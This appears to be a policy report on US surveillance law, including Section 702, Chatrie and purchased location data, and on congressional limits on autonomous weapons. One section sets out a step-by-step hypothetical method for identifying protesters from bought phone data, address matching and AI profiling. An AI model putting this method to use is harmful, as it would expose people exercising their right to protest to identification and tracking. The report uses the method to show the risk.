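|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying international telegrams | 1945 | 1975 | 1978 | FISA required court orders |
| Wiretapping outside FISA after 11 September | 2001 | 2005 | 2008 | Congress authorised much of it, under rules that a court approves |
| Collecting phone records in bulk | 2001 | 2013 | 2015 | The USA FREEDOM Act ended it |

Congress acted within three years of exposure each time. Secrecy accounted for 30 of the 33 years of delay for the telegrams and 12 of the 14 for the phone records, which suggests that earlier disclosure would have shortened the delay more than faster legislation. But disclosure does not determine how Congress responds, and in 2008 Congress legalized most of what the press had exposed.

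### Section 702 and searches for Americans

The 2008 law added Section 702 to FISA. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the FISA court the programme's rules, including how agencies will choose targets and handle the messages they collect. The court reviews these rules but does not approve each target. Agencies then order American companies, such as email providers, to hand over the targets' communications. In 2024 there were about 290,000 targets.

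Whenever a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies also collect the American's messages. The government has never published an estimate of how many Americans this affects. The FBI can search part of the collection using an American's name, phone number or email address. Critics call this a backdoor search, because the FBI would have needed a warrant to collect the same messages by targeting the American directly.

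A 2022 FISA court opinion, which the government released a year later, described extensive misuse. News organisations counted more than 278,000 improper searches. FBI staff had searched for information on people arrested during the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

The number of searches has since fallen sharply. According to the director of national intelligence's yearly transparency reports, the FBI ran up to 3.4 million searches for Americans in the year to November 2021, about 57,000 in 2023 and about 5,500 in 2024. In one important change, the FBI's system stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default in 2021, so staff had to choose to include it. The fall also partly reflects a new way of counting, and more than half of the 2021 total came from one investigation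 into foreign hacking.

These figures depend on what the FBI counts as a search. In 2024 the Justice Department found that FBI staff had been using a filter to pick out particular people's messages from a target's correspondence without recording this as a search. The figures are still good evidence that outside scrutiny changed the FBI's behaviour, but the executive branch compiles them and can miss some searches.

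In 2024, after investigations into the FBI's misuse of the Section 702 databases, Congress restricted the bureau's access to them through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, according to the AI policy group ARI. An amendment that would have required a warrant for most searches for Americans failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

### What happened when the authority expired

Section 702 has had an expiry date since 2008, so supporters have had to win a vote every few years to keep it. The 2024 renewal lasted two years, to April 2026. President Trump wanted another 18 months without reforms. Republican defections defeated both that proposal and a five-year renewal, so Congress extended the authority only to 30 April, according to PBS's *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies* (2026) and Michigan Public (2026). At a minimum, the holdouts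 wanted the FBI to need a probable-cause warrant before seeing Americans' information, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal, 235 to 191. The bill increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to provide written statements for searches involving Americans, ABC News (2026) reported. The next day Congress settled for another short extension, to 12 June. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long sought a warrant requirement, supported it in return for a commitment on declassifying a recent FISA court opinion, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026).

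A procedural vote on extending Section 702 of FISA failed in the Senate on 5 June, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). Six days later the House also failed to pass a short extension and left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Section 702 expired for the first time on 12 June.

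The warrant dispute was only part of the reason Section 702 expired. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blamed Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill he could not pass. He had also picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Democratic support for renewal then collapsed, as Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

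McKinney (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, welcomed the expiry of Section 702. But existing court orders allow the NSA and other agencies to continue the surveillance until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge. The expiry date forced Congress to vote and gave a minority of members bargaining power they would otherwise have lacked. It did not end collection, because a court approval granted before the deadline outlasted the law.

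By 20 November Congress had not renewed Section 702. The senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, wanted to renew it before a new Congress with Democratic majorities took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law. Congress had used the NDAA in December 2023 to extend Section 702 for four months. Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving them.

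### Phone data and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment usually requires a warrant for a search in a criminal investigation. The Supreme Court made a large exception, known as the third-party doctrine, when it held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by their bank (*United States v. Miller*, 1976) or in the phone numbers they dial (*Smith v. Maryland*, 1979). The Court reasoned in both cases that the customer had voluntarily given the information to a company and taken the risk that the company would pass it on.

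Mobile phones made this exception much more important, because they constantly send information to companies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court declined to extend it to phone location records. Police had obtained a robbery suspect's records from his phone carriers without a warrant. The records showed his location an average of 101 times a day, to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. It reasoned that they revealed far more than bank slips, and that people do not truly choose to share their location by carrying a phone.

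Eight years later the Supreme Court extended this reasoning in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The case concerned a geofence warrant, which makes a company identify the phones that were near a place at a given time. After an armed robbery at a Virginia credit union in May 2019, police drew a circle with a 150-metre radius around the site. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been inside the circle during one hour. The police chose nine users and received data on their movements over two hours, then chose three and received their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

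On 29 June 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that obtaining this data was a search. Google's Location History recorded a phone's position about 720 times a day, to within 20 metres, and could show which floor of a building the phone was on. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that even a short period can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the police could choose any two hours from a complete record. She added that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

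The ruling may not help Chatrie. The Court left it to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and whether prosecutors may use the evidence anyway because the police relied on the warrant in good faith. The ruling also took a long time. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, almost a year before the Court ruled, Google largely ended this use of its data by starting to store Location History on users' own devices. It says it can no longer answer such warrants.

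### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

Both cases concerned police who demanded data from a company. Agencies can also buy data, and neither decision settles whether they need a warrant to do so. Many phone apps collect location data and pass it to advertisers and data brokers, companies that combine and resell personal information. A 1986 statute stops phone and internet companies from handing customer records directly to the government without legal process, but mostly does not cover brokers. The FBI may therefore be able to get a record from a broker that a phone company could not give it directly.

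State attorneys general wrote in a March 2026 letter that the Department of Homeland Security has bought location data since at least 2017 (New Mexico Department of Justice, 2026). The press revealed such purchases in 2020. The Pentagon was one of the buyers, and its data included records from a Muslim prayer app, according to POGO's *Police Quietly Obtain Private Location Data with a Checkbook* (2022). In December 2023, the NSA confirmed to Senator Ron Wyden that it bought records of Americans' internet connections. FBI director Kash Patel has also acknowledged buying commercial data, which he said "has led to some valuable intelligence for us", as quoted by My Privacy Blog.

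Tokson (2024) found in *Government Purchases of Private Data* that most government bodies treat these purchases as a valid way around the Fourth Amendment, though some have concluded that it applies. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, does not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence purposes, according to ARI. Rahbar (2022) explains in *Laundering Data* that the legal basis for this view is that the Fourth Amendment does not regulate open-market transactions, and that courts had not decided whether *Carpenter* changed that for location data.

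*Chatrie* gives opponents of government data purchases a better argument. If using a phone does not mean sharing one's movements with the world, an app company's decision to sell the record should not remove the user's privacy. In an interview that Resch recounts in *Surveillance for Sale*, Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, compares the purchases to police without a warrant paying a landlord for a spare key. The analogy is imperfect because a data broker, unlike a landlord with a key, may lawfully sell to many customers. The government can also point out that the seller is willing, whereas the police in *Chatrie* used a legal order.

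A court may not answer the question soon. People whose data an agency has bought will rarely know, so the standing problem from *Clapper* recurs. The clearest opportunity for a ruling would be a criminal trial in which prosecutors disclose that they used purchased data, but intelligence work seldom leads to a trial. According to the Brennan Center (2026), a working group for the director of national intelligence also concluded that nobody in the intelligence community knows precisely what data the community has bought.

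### How purchased data could identify a city's protesters

Until recently, the work involved also limited surveillance. *Chatrie* repeats an earlier observation that following a suspect for a long time was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". Digital records removed much of the work of collecting information, and AI does the same for interpreting it. The hypothetical example below shows how this could work, using assumed numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

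Suppose 40,000 people in a large city join protest marches over one summer, and an agency wants to know who they are.

1. The agency buys three months of location data for the whole city. The records carry no names, only an advertising number for each phone, with times and coordinates. If the data covers a quarter of all phones, it includes about 10,000 protesters.
2. Software draws a boundary around the route of each march and selects the phones that moved along it for at least half an hour. This removes most passers-by.
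3. For each selected phone, the software finds where it spends the night and where it spends working hours. These are probably the owner's home and workplace.
4. The agency matches the addresses with commercial files on residents, property and employment. If this works for four phones out of five, it has 8,000 names.
5. An AI system reads each person's public social media posts and adds any browsing, travel or vehicle records the agency has bought. It writes a profile of each person, notes who travelled together and suggests who the organisers are. Some of the 30,000 protesters missing from the location data now appear as friends or in photographs.

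If the fifth step took an analyst an hour per person, 8,000 profiles would take about four years of full-time work, and an agency would probably not attempt it. Software that needed a minute per profile and handled a hundred at a time would finish in 80 minutes and could repeat the work after every march.

The third step works because patterns of movement are distinctive. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) examined 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people and found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. In June 2020 the data broker Mobilewalla used phone data to estimate the age, sex and race of people at protests in four American cities, and published the results for groups without naming individuals. Data from brokers is usually less complete than Google's Location History, so an agency using it would miss some protesters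 and list some people who weren't protesting. If only 5 per cent of the 8,000 names were wrong, the list would include 400 such people, who might have been reporting on a march or living on its route.

Most agencies read the law as requiring no warrant for any of these purchases, and anyone may read public posts. A geofence warrant for the same marches would require a judge to find probable cause. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it makes an exception for records relevant to authorised law enforcement. An agency could invoke that exception if someone had broken windows at one of the marches.

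The Supreme Court has come close to addressing this example. Kagan listed "a protest march" among the places that Location History could be used to surveil after the fact. But marches take place in public, and it is not fully settled how her reasoning applies to tools that track people only in public. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* considers it unlikely that the courts would protect people inside a church or clinic while letting the government track everyone who enters and leaves.

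AI raises a similar problem for data collected under Section 702. The rules on searches are designed for a person who types in a name and can give a reason for the search. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, asked people to imagine "that you turned AI loose on these databases", in remarks quoted by Prophecy Update (2026). A system that sorts every message and reports suspicious patterns may never search for a particular American, so a yearly count of searches could fall while scrutiny of Americans increased.

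### The case for these powers, and the reply

The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702, according to NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). Intelligence officials argue that foreign targets change phones and accounts too quickly for individual warrants, and that foreigners abroad have no Fourth Amendment rights. They also oppose requiring a warrant to search data the government already holds. A search for an American's email address may reveal that foreign hackers are attacking that person, but the FBI could rarely show probable cause of a crime at that early stage.

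The government's best argument for buying commercial data is that it would be odd to forbid the FBI to buy what an advertiser or a foreign intelligence service can. AI strengthens the practical case, because agencies hold more material than their staff can read and a missed message may be about an attack.

Civil liberties groups answer that the briefing figure measures the value of the whole programme, most of which they would leave in place. It does not show how often searches for Americans produce something important. The privacy oversight board's work partly supports both sides. It found the phone records programme of little use but Section 702 valuable, and in 2023 a majority still recommended that a court approve searches for Americans. An exception for emergencies and for victims of hacking would answer much of the officials' objection, and would protect privacy more than a general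 exemption from the warrant rule.

Opponents of government purchases reply that advertisers, unlike the police, cannot arrest anyone. POGO's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole* points out that under a ban the police could still use location data, but would need the same warrant or court order they need when they demand it from a company. It cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 80 per cent of Americans agreed that agencies should get a warrant before buying such data. The fact that foreign buyers can get the data is a better argument for restricting brokers' sales in general than for letting the government buy it too.

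### Bills in Congress

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant or other court order to obtain. Its sponsors introduced it in 2021. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. Montana adopted a similar rule in 2025, but it binds only the state's own agencies.

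In 2026 Wyden and the Republican Senator Mike Lee proposed the Government Surveillance Reform Act with members of both parties in the House. The bill would require law enforcement agencies to get a warrant to buy such data, according to Developments Today's *The Loophole at the Heart of American Surveillance*. Wyden said advances in AI and the growth of commercial data had "far outpaced the laws protecting Americans' privacy", as quoted in RSN's *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI's Warrantless Wiretap Access*. The sponsors tried to use the renewal of Section 702 to pass these limits, because that authority lapses unless Congress acts, while the purchases can continue indefinitely. Six years after the press revealed the purchases, no federal statute required a warrant for them, although Congress had acted within three years of each earlier exposure.

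Two other bills deal with AI directly. The AI Guardrails Act, from Senator Elissa Slotkin, would ban AI-aided mass surveillance of American individuals or groups, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. The ban would apply only to the Pentagon, not to the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff covers more agencies but would only require the attorney general and the director of national intelligence to report every use of AI with access to FISA data that still includes unmasked details about Americans. Neither bill had moved beyond introduction by 3 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

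## Congress and autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had a written rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since November 2012. The directive is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can waive or replace it without anyone else's consent. For three years Congress mainly asked the Pentagon to report on how it was using the directive. In June 2026, a few months after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, a Senate committee voted to turn much of the directive into law.

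### What the directive requires

The directive covers autonomous weapons, which select their own targets, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, as many homing missiles do. Under the current version, from January 2023, both kinds must be designed to let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

According to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, the directive requires "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" someone uses a weapon, but not manual control of the weapon itself (cited in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI). A person could assess an area and decide to launch a weapon that then operates on its own, without approving each shot.

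Suppose a commander knows that enemy radar vehicles are hidden in an empty valley. She releases ten drones that can recognise such vehicles, and limits them to the valley and to two hours. Nobody sees a target before a drone strikes it, but she has still judged the place, the time, the type of target and the risk to civilians. The Pentagon could reasonably find that judgment sufficient. If she sent the same drones over a crowded town, she could judge much less at launch, because the software would have to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones as people moved around them.

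The word "appropriate" allows for this difference, but it lets the Pentagon decide how much judgment each case needs. The phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract applies only where a law or policy "requires human control". If the directive requires judgment but not control, the Pentagon could argue that the directive doesn't trigger the clause.

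New autonomous weapons normally go through two reviews by senior officials. Before formal development starts, a project needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They consider, among other things, whether the design allows for human judgment and whether the weapon will stop or request instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. Before the military uses the weapon in operations, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the three officials decide again using test results.

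Some weapons are exempt from these reviews. Semi-autonomous weapons generally are, and so are supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles.

Any of the reviewing officials can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews when there is an "urgent military need". A lawyer must still check that the weapon is legal. But everyone involved in requesting or granting a waiver works for the Pentagon, and the deputy secretary reports directly to the secretary. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, is one of the officials who can request a waiver.

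### Three years of reporting rules

Congress began by asking for information. Basumallik and colleagues describe how it added a requirement to the NDAA, the yearly defence policy law, in each of three consecutive years.

| Law | What the Pentagon must tell the defence committees | When |
|---|---|---|
| FY24 NDAA | Any change to Directive 3000.09, and the reasons for it | In a briefing within 30 days of the change |
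| FY25 NDAA | Which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| FY26 NDAA, section 1061 | Each waiver, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | In writing within 30 days of the waiver |

Section 1061 is the most useful of the three because it applies when the Pentagon departs from its own rule. The notice must be unclassified, so members of Congress can discuss it in public, although the Pentagon may add a classified annex.

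All three rules give Congress more information but no power to refuse. The Pentagon reports a change or waiver after making it, and a short operation can begin and end within 30 days. The US raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 took less than a day.

The reporting rules also depend on how the Pentagon classifies a system. If software proposes targets and an officer approves each one, the system does not count as an autonomous weapon because a person still selects the target, though the officer may have only a few seconds to review each proposal. The system therefore needs no senior review or waiver, and Congress receives no notice under section 1061. Claude's reported role in the Iran campaign, generating proposed targets for commanders, appears to be exempt for this reason.

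### The president orders a rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, so the description above covers the 2023 text.

The same memorandum told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to update their buying procedures within 120 days to ensure "the rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". That instruction is about speed, and a new directive could still either loosen the reviews or extend them to software that the 2023 version does not cover.

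The order shows how weak the directive is as a limit. Trump could have it rewritten without a vote in Congress, and the FY24 law entitles the defence committees only to a briefing within a month of the change. If the Pentagon met its deadline, Congress might not have heard the reasons until early October.

Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the FY27 NDAA, which would write the directive's main standard and review process into law. The Pentagon could then add to these requirements but could not remove any of them without Congress.

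### What the 2026 bills would change

Several members of Congress, mainly Democrats, introduced bills on military AI in 2026. They disagreed about what a person must do before a weapon kills someone and about whether the rule should be in a statute.

| Proposal | Main rule | What the Senate committee did with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | A person must authorise the use of lethal force by an autonomous weapon, and AI may not launch a nuclear weapon | Included a nuclear launch ban, but preferred "human judgment" as the standard for other weapons |
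| Gillibrand's bill, 2 June | AI may not be used for targeting nuclear weapons | Left this ban out |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff), 8 June | Design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Chose a different bill as its model |
| Coons-Reed bill, 8 June | Human judgment, backed by detailed requirements for design, testing and records | Largely followed it |
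| Kelly-Subramanyam bill | People keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force | Adopted substantial parts |

The committee's Republican majority accepted the language into the main text of the bill, according to the Arms Control Association. This gave the language a better chance of becoming law than it would have had in a separate bill from the minority party. Jack Reed, who wrote the model bill with Chris Coons, is the committee's senior Democrat.

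The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but listed the requirements a weapon must meet to satisfy it. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or end an attack. The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and give its controllers enough data to monitor it. It must also keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets, and comply with the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

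In the valley example, the commander could still release the ten drones without approving each strike, but she or an operator would have to be able to watch them and call them off. Afterwards, an investigator could find out why a drone had attacked a particular vehicle. Slotkin's rule might be stricter. If it requires a person to authorise each killing, nobody could use the drones this way against vehicles with crews. If launching the drones counts as authorisation, the rule differs little from the directive.

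Senator Mark Kelly's proposed standard concerns who is accountable for an autonomous weapon's actions. The committee's text requires that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, describe the aim as keeping humans in authority over lethal force. Assigning responsibility stops an officer from blaming the software after a mistake, but it does less to prevent the mistake, because a commander can be formally responsible for a weapon whose behaviour she could not practically predict.

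Supervision can also exist in name only. If one operator watches 50 drones, and each finds a possible target every five minutes, she has to make ten decisions a minute, or one every six seconds. She has a screen and a stop button, so the system appears to meet the requirement, but she cannot examine what she is approving. A limit on the number of weapons per operator, or a minimum time for review, would address this more directly than a general duty to allow supervision.

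The Senate committee also wanted an incident repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Aviation regulators use similar reports to find faults before they cause crashes. A shared record of weapons incidents could reveal that different units had met the same fault, which each might otherwise treat as an isolated accident.

Much would depend on testing. The committee assigned the Pentagon's operational test office to check that the weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts to them. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds, and Hegseth had already cut about half its staff in 2025. If Congress gives the office this work without restoring its funding, the tests may be late or superficial.

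### The House committee's different approach

The House Armed Services Committee would have left the rule in the directive and told the Pentagon to revise it. Its version would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change".

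Unlike the directive, the House text would cover software that draws up target lists for people to approve. Recent experience suggests that this is where AI already has the most influence on who is attacked. But the House text is a looser limit, because the Pentagon would write the details in an internal policy that it could still interpret and waive. A bill that combined the House committee's scope with the Senate committee's statutory requirements would be stronger than either text.

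### Nuclear launch

The clearest prohibition in the Senate committee's text would forbid the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed such a ban in 2023, including the Democrats Ed Markey and Ted Lieu and the Republican Ken Buck.

Before the committee acted, the Biden administration had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. In the FY25 NDAA, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not undermine the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. A declaration of policy is weaker than a ban because it does not directly forbid anything.

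President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China also agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had made this commitment together. But neither country can inspect the other's command systems to check compliance, and no court or legislature can enforce a promise between leaders.

The 2022 policy was broader than the proposed ban in that it covered the information that reaches the president as well as the order to launch. A president who believes missiles are approaching may have only minutes to decide. If AI has assessed the warning and ranked the possible responses, it can strongly influence a decision that a human formally makes. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly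 because a real attack would probably have involved many more. A ban on automated launch would preserve the president's decision but would not guarantee that someone in Petrov's position could question the warning.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal would have dealt with part of this problem by banning AI from nuclear targeting, but the Senate committee left out the targeting ban. The launch ban is valuable because a later president could not withdraw it alone. But it was among the easiest limits to agree on, since no recent administration has asked to let a machine decide on a nuclear attack. Agreement on it is therefore weak evidence that Congress can impose a limit the Pentagon opposes.

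### From committee to final text

The NDAA is one of the few bills that Congress treats as essential every year, so members attach many other proposals to it. Even this bill ran into trouble in 2026, although the House Armed Services Committee's Republican chairman, Mike Rogers, and its senior Democrat, Adam Smith, jointly released draft proposals on 26 May (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). In their *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027*, the committee's Democrats described the resulting bill as a continuation of "strong bipartisan work".

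By July most Democrats opposed the bill because of the war in Iran. Smith argued that supporting anything in defence meant supporting the war. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in mid-July, and the House passed its own on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans also arranged to attach a voter identification bill that Trump wanted, although Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes for it. The limits on autonomous weapons now depended on two disputes unrelated to AI, one over the war and the other over voter identification.

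In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include strong rules in the final bill. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated language, drawn from its June bill and the House-passed version. The House released a text the same day. The two texts still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

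Neither text was law at that point. The clauses described above are the committees' summer proposals, and the negotiators may have kept, weakened or dropped them. Even if the Senate committee's rules were kept unchanged, they would come 14 years after the first version of the directive.

### Two timetables

The FY26 NDAA, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, also contains a broader plan for checking military AI. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to form a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon must then use the framework to assess its major AI systems. The deadlines for these steps are much longer than those the executive has set for buying AI.

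| Task | Ordered | Deadline | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts | By Hegseth, 9 January 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 180 days |
| Rewrite Directive 3000.09 | By Trump, 5 June 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 90 days |
| Update procedures for buying advanced models | By Trump, 5 June 2026 | 3 October 2026 | 120 days |
| Write the assessment framework | By Congress, 18 December 2025 | 1 June 2027 | More than 17 months |
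| Assess major AI systems in use | By Congress, 18 December 2025 | 1 January 2028 | More than two years |

The comparison is a little unfair to Congress, because designing a good test takes longer than adding a sentence to a contract. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress sometimes makes the opposite mistake and gives agencies too little time. But developers release new frontier models several times a year. By January 2028, the Pentagon may have replaced many of the models it was using when Trump signed the law, and commanders will have used some of them in combat before anyone assessed them under the framework.

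The definition of a major system creates another gap. It covers systems with at least 500 Pentagon users a year and excludes those still in research or testing. Section 1533 would require the Pentagon to assess a popular office assistant, but it is unclear how far the framework would apply to a powerful targeting tool, which might have only a few dozen users in one headquarters.

Congress also left the content of the performance standards it required to the Pentagon. The law sets no minimum score or error rate, with good reason, since a number written into a statute in 2025 could be obsolete by 2028 and hard to change. But this means the Pentagon will decide both what counts as passing and whether its own systems have passed.

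The same law required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026 to plan for far more capable AI. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. By the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing that the Pentagon had set it up, though the law did not require an announcement. The committee has no budget or staff of its own and is required to meet only once every three months. In March Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Hegseth for a briefing on it, and the commentary suggests that persistent interest like this from even a few members could keep the work going.

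### The military case for speed

Some weapons have to act faster than people can. If a missile travelling at 800 metres a second comes over the horizon 24 kilometres from a ship, the crew has 30 seconds to respond. If ten arrive together, the crew has three seconds for each. This is why navies have used automatic defences for decades, and the directive already exempts supervised ones from senior review.

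Officers now make a similar argument about attack. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, as both sides have done in Ukraine, but a drone that can finish its attack alone is still useful without the link. A rule that operators must always be able to intervene could make such drones unusable where jamming is heaviest. Requiring drones to break off an attack when they lose contact would let an enemy protect itself just by jamming the signal.

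Supporters of moving quickly add that a limit on American forces does not bind China or Russia. Hegseth argued in his January memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Many senators accept a version of this view. The Senate committee that proposed the new rules also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and AI, and it largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons.

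More human involvement does not always save lives, either. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the plane climbing, but the crew, under pressure during a battle with small boats, believed it was descending to attack. Software that was better than the frightened crew at recognising an airliner could have prevented those deaths.

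### The case for binding rules

A reliable autonomous weapon would be an improvement, but someone has to establish that it is reliable before it is used in combat. In 2003, during the Iraq war, Patriot missile batteries shot down one British and one American jet, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. The crews were supervising the weapon but had little time or reason to doubt it.

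Automation also changes the scale of errors. If an AI system identifies targets correctly 99 per cent of the time and the military attacks 10,000 of them, about 100 will be wrong. Human analysts may make more mistakes than that, but different analysts tend to make different mistakes. A fault in one model can affect every unit that uses it on the same day, and faster attacks leave less time to notice the fault.

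The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but a commander should have to answer for deciding whether a target is worth their lives. Records of how a weapon chose its targets would help investigators distinguish a software fault from a reckless order, and the families of the dead might at least learn what happened.

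Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that steps by members of Congress still leave important gaps in the protection of civilians. For example, the Senate committee's detailed rules focus on weapons that act autonomously, but a hurried officer who approves a faulty target list can cause the same harm with an ordinary bomb.

The argument for speed is strongest for missile defence, where delay is fatal and few civilians are likely to be in the line of fire. It is much weaker for target lists that headquarters staff prepare hours or days ahead. Rules could reflect that difference by requiring more human review when there is more time. Several of the proposed requirements, such as keeping records and reporting incidents, take none of the operator's time during an attack.

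### Who could enforce a statute

Putting the directive into law would stop the Pentagon from rewriting it on its own, but would not by itself give anyone outside the Pentagon a way to make the armed forces comply. American courts have usually refused to judge military operations.

The families of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and the companies that built the Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because US law bars such claims when they arise from combat. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that officials linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners sued, and in 2010 the D.C. Circuit held that the decision to attack was a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress.

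In 2017, the same court dismissed a case over two Yemeni men killed in a drone strike. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required the dismissal, but asked who else would restrain the president and wrote that "congressional oversight is a joke".

A detailed statute would help courts a little. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), a dispute about how passports record a birth in Jerusalem, the Supreme Court held that judges can apply a specific law even when it involves foreign policy. A court could more easily decide whether a weapon keeps the records a statute requires than whether a commander used "appropriate" judgment. But someone with standing would still have to sue. Anthropic could sue over its exclusion because it was an American company with documented losses. A family in a war zone may not know that software chose the target, and the evidence will probably be classified.

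The armed forces can punish members who break the rules, inspectors general can investigate, and a statute would give military lawyers a firmer reason to object to a weapon. These checks matter in daily practice, but they operate inside the Pentagon, and Trump dismissed its inspector general, among others, in January 2025.

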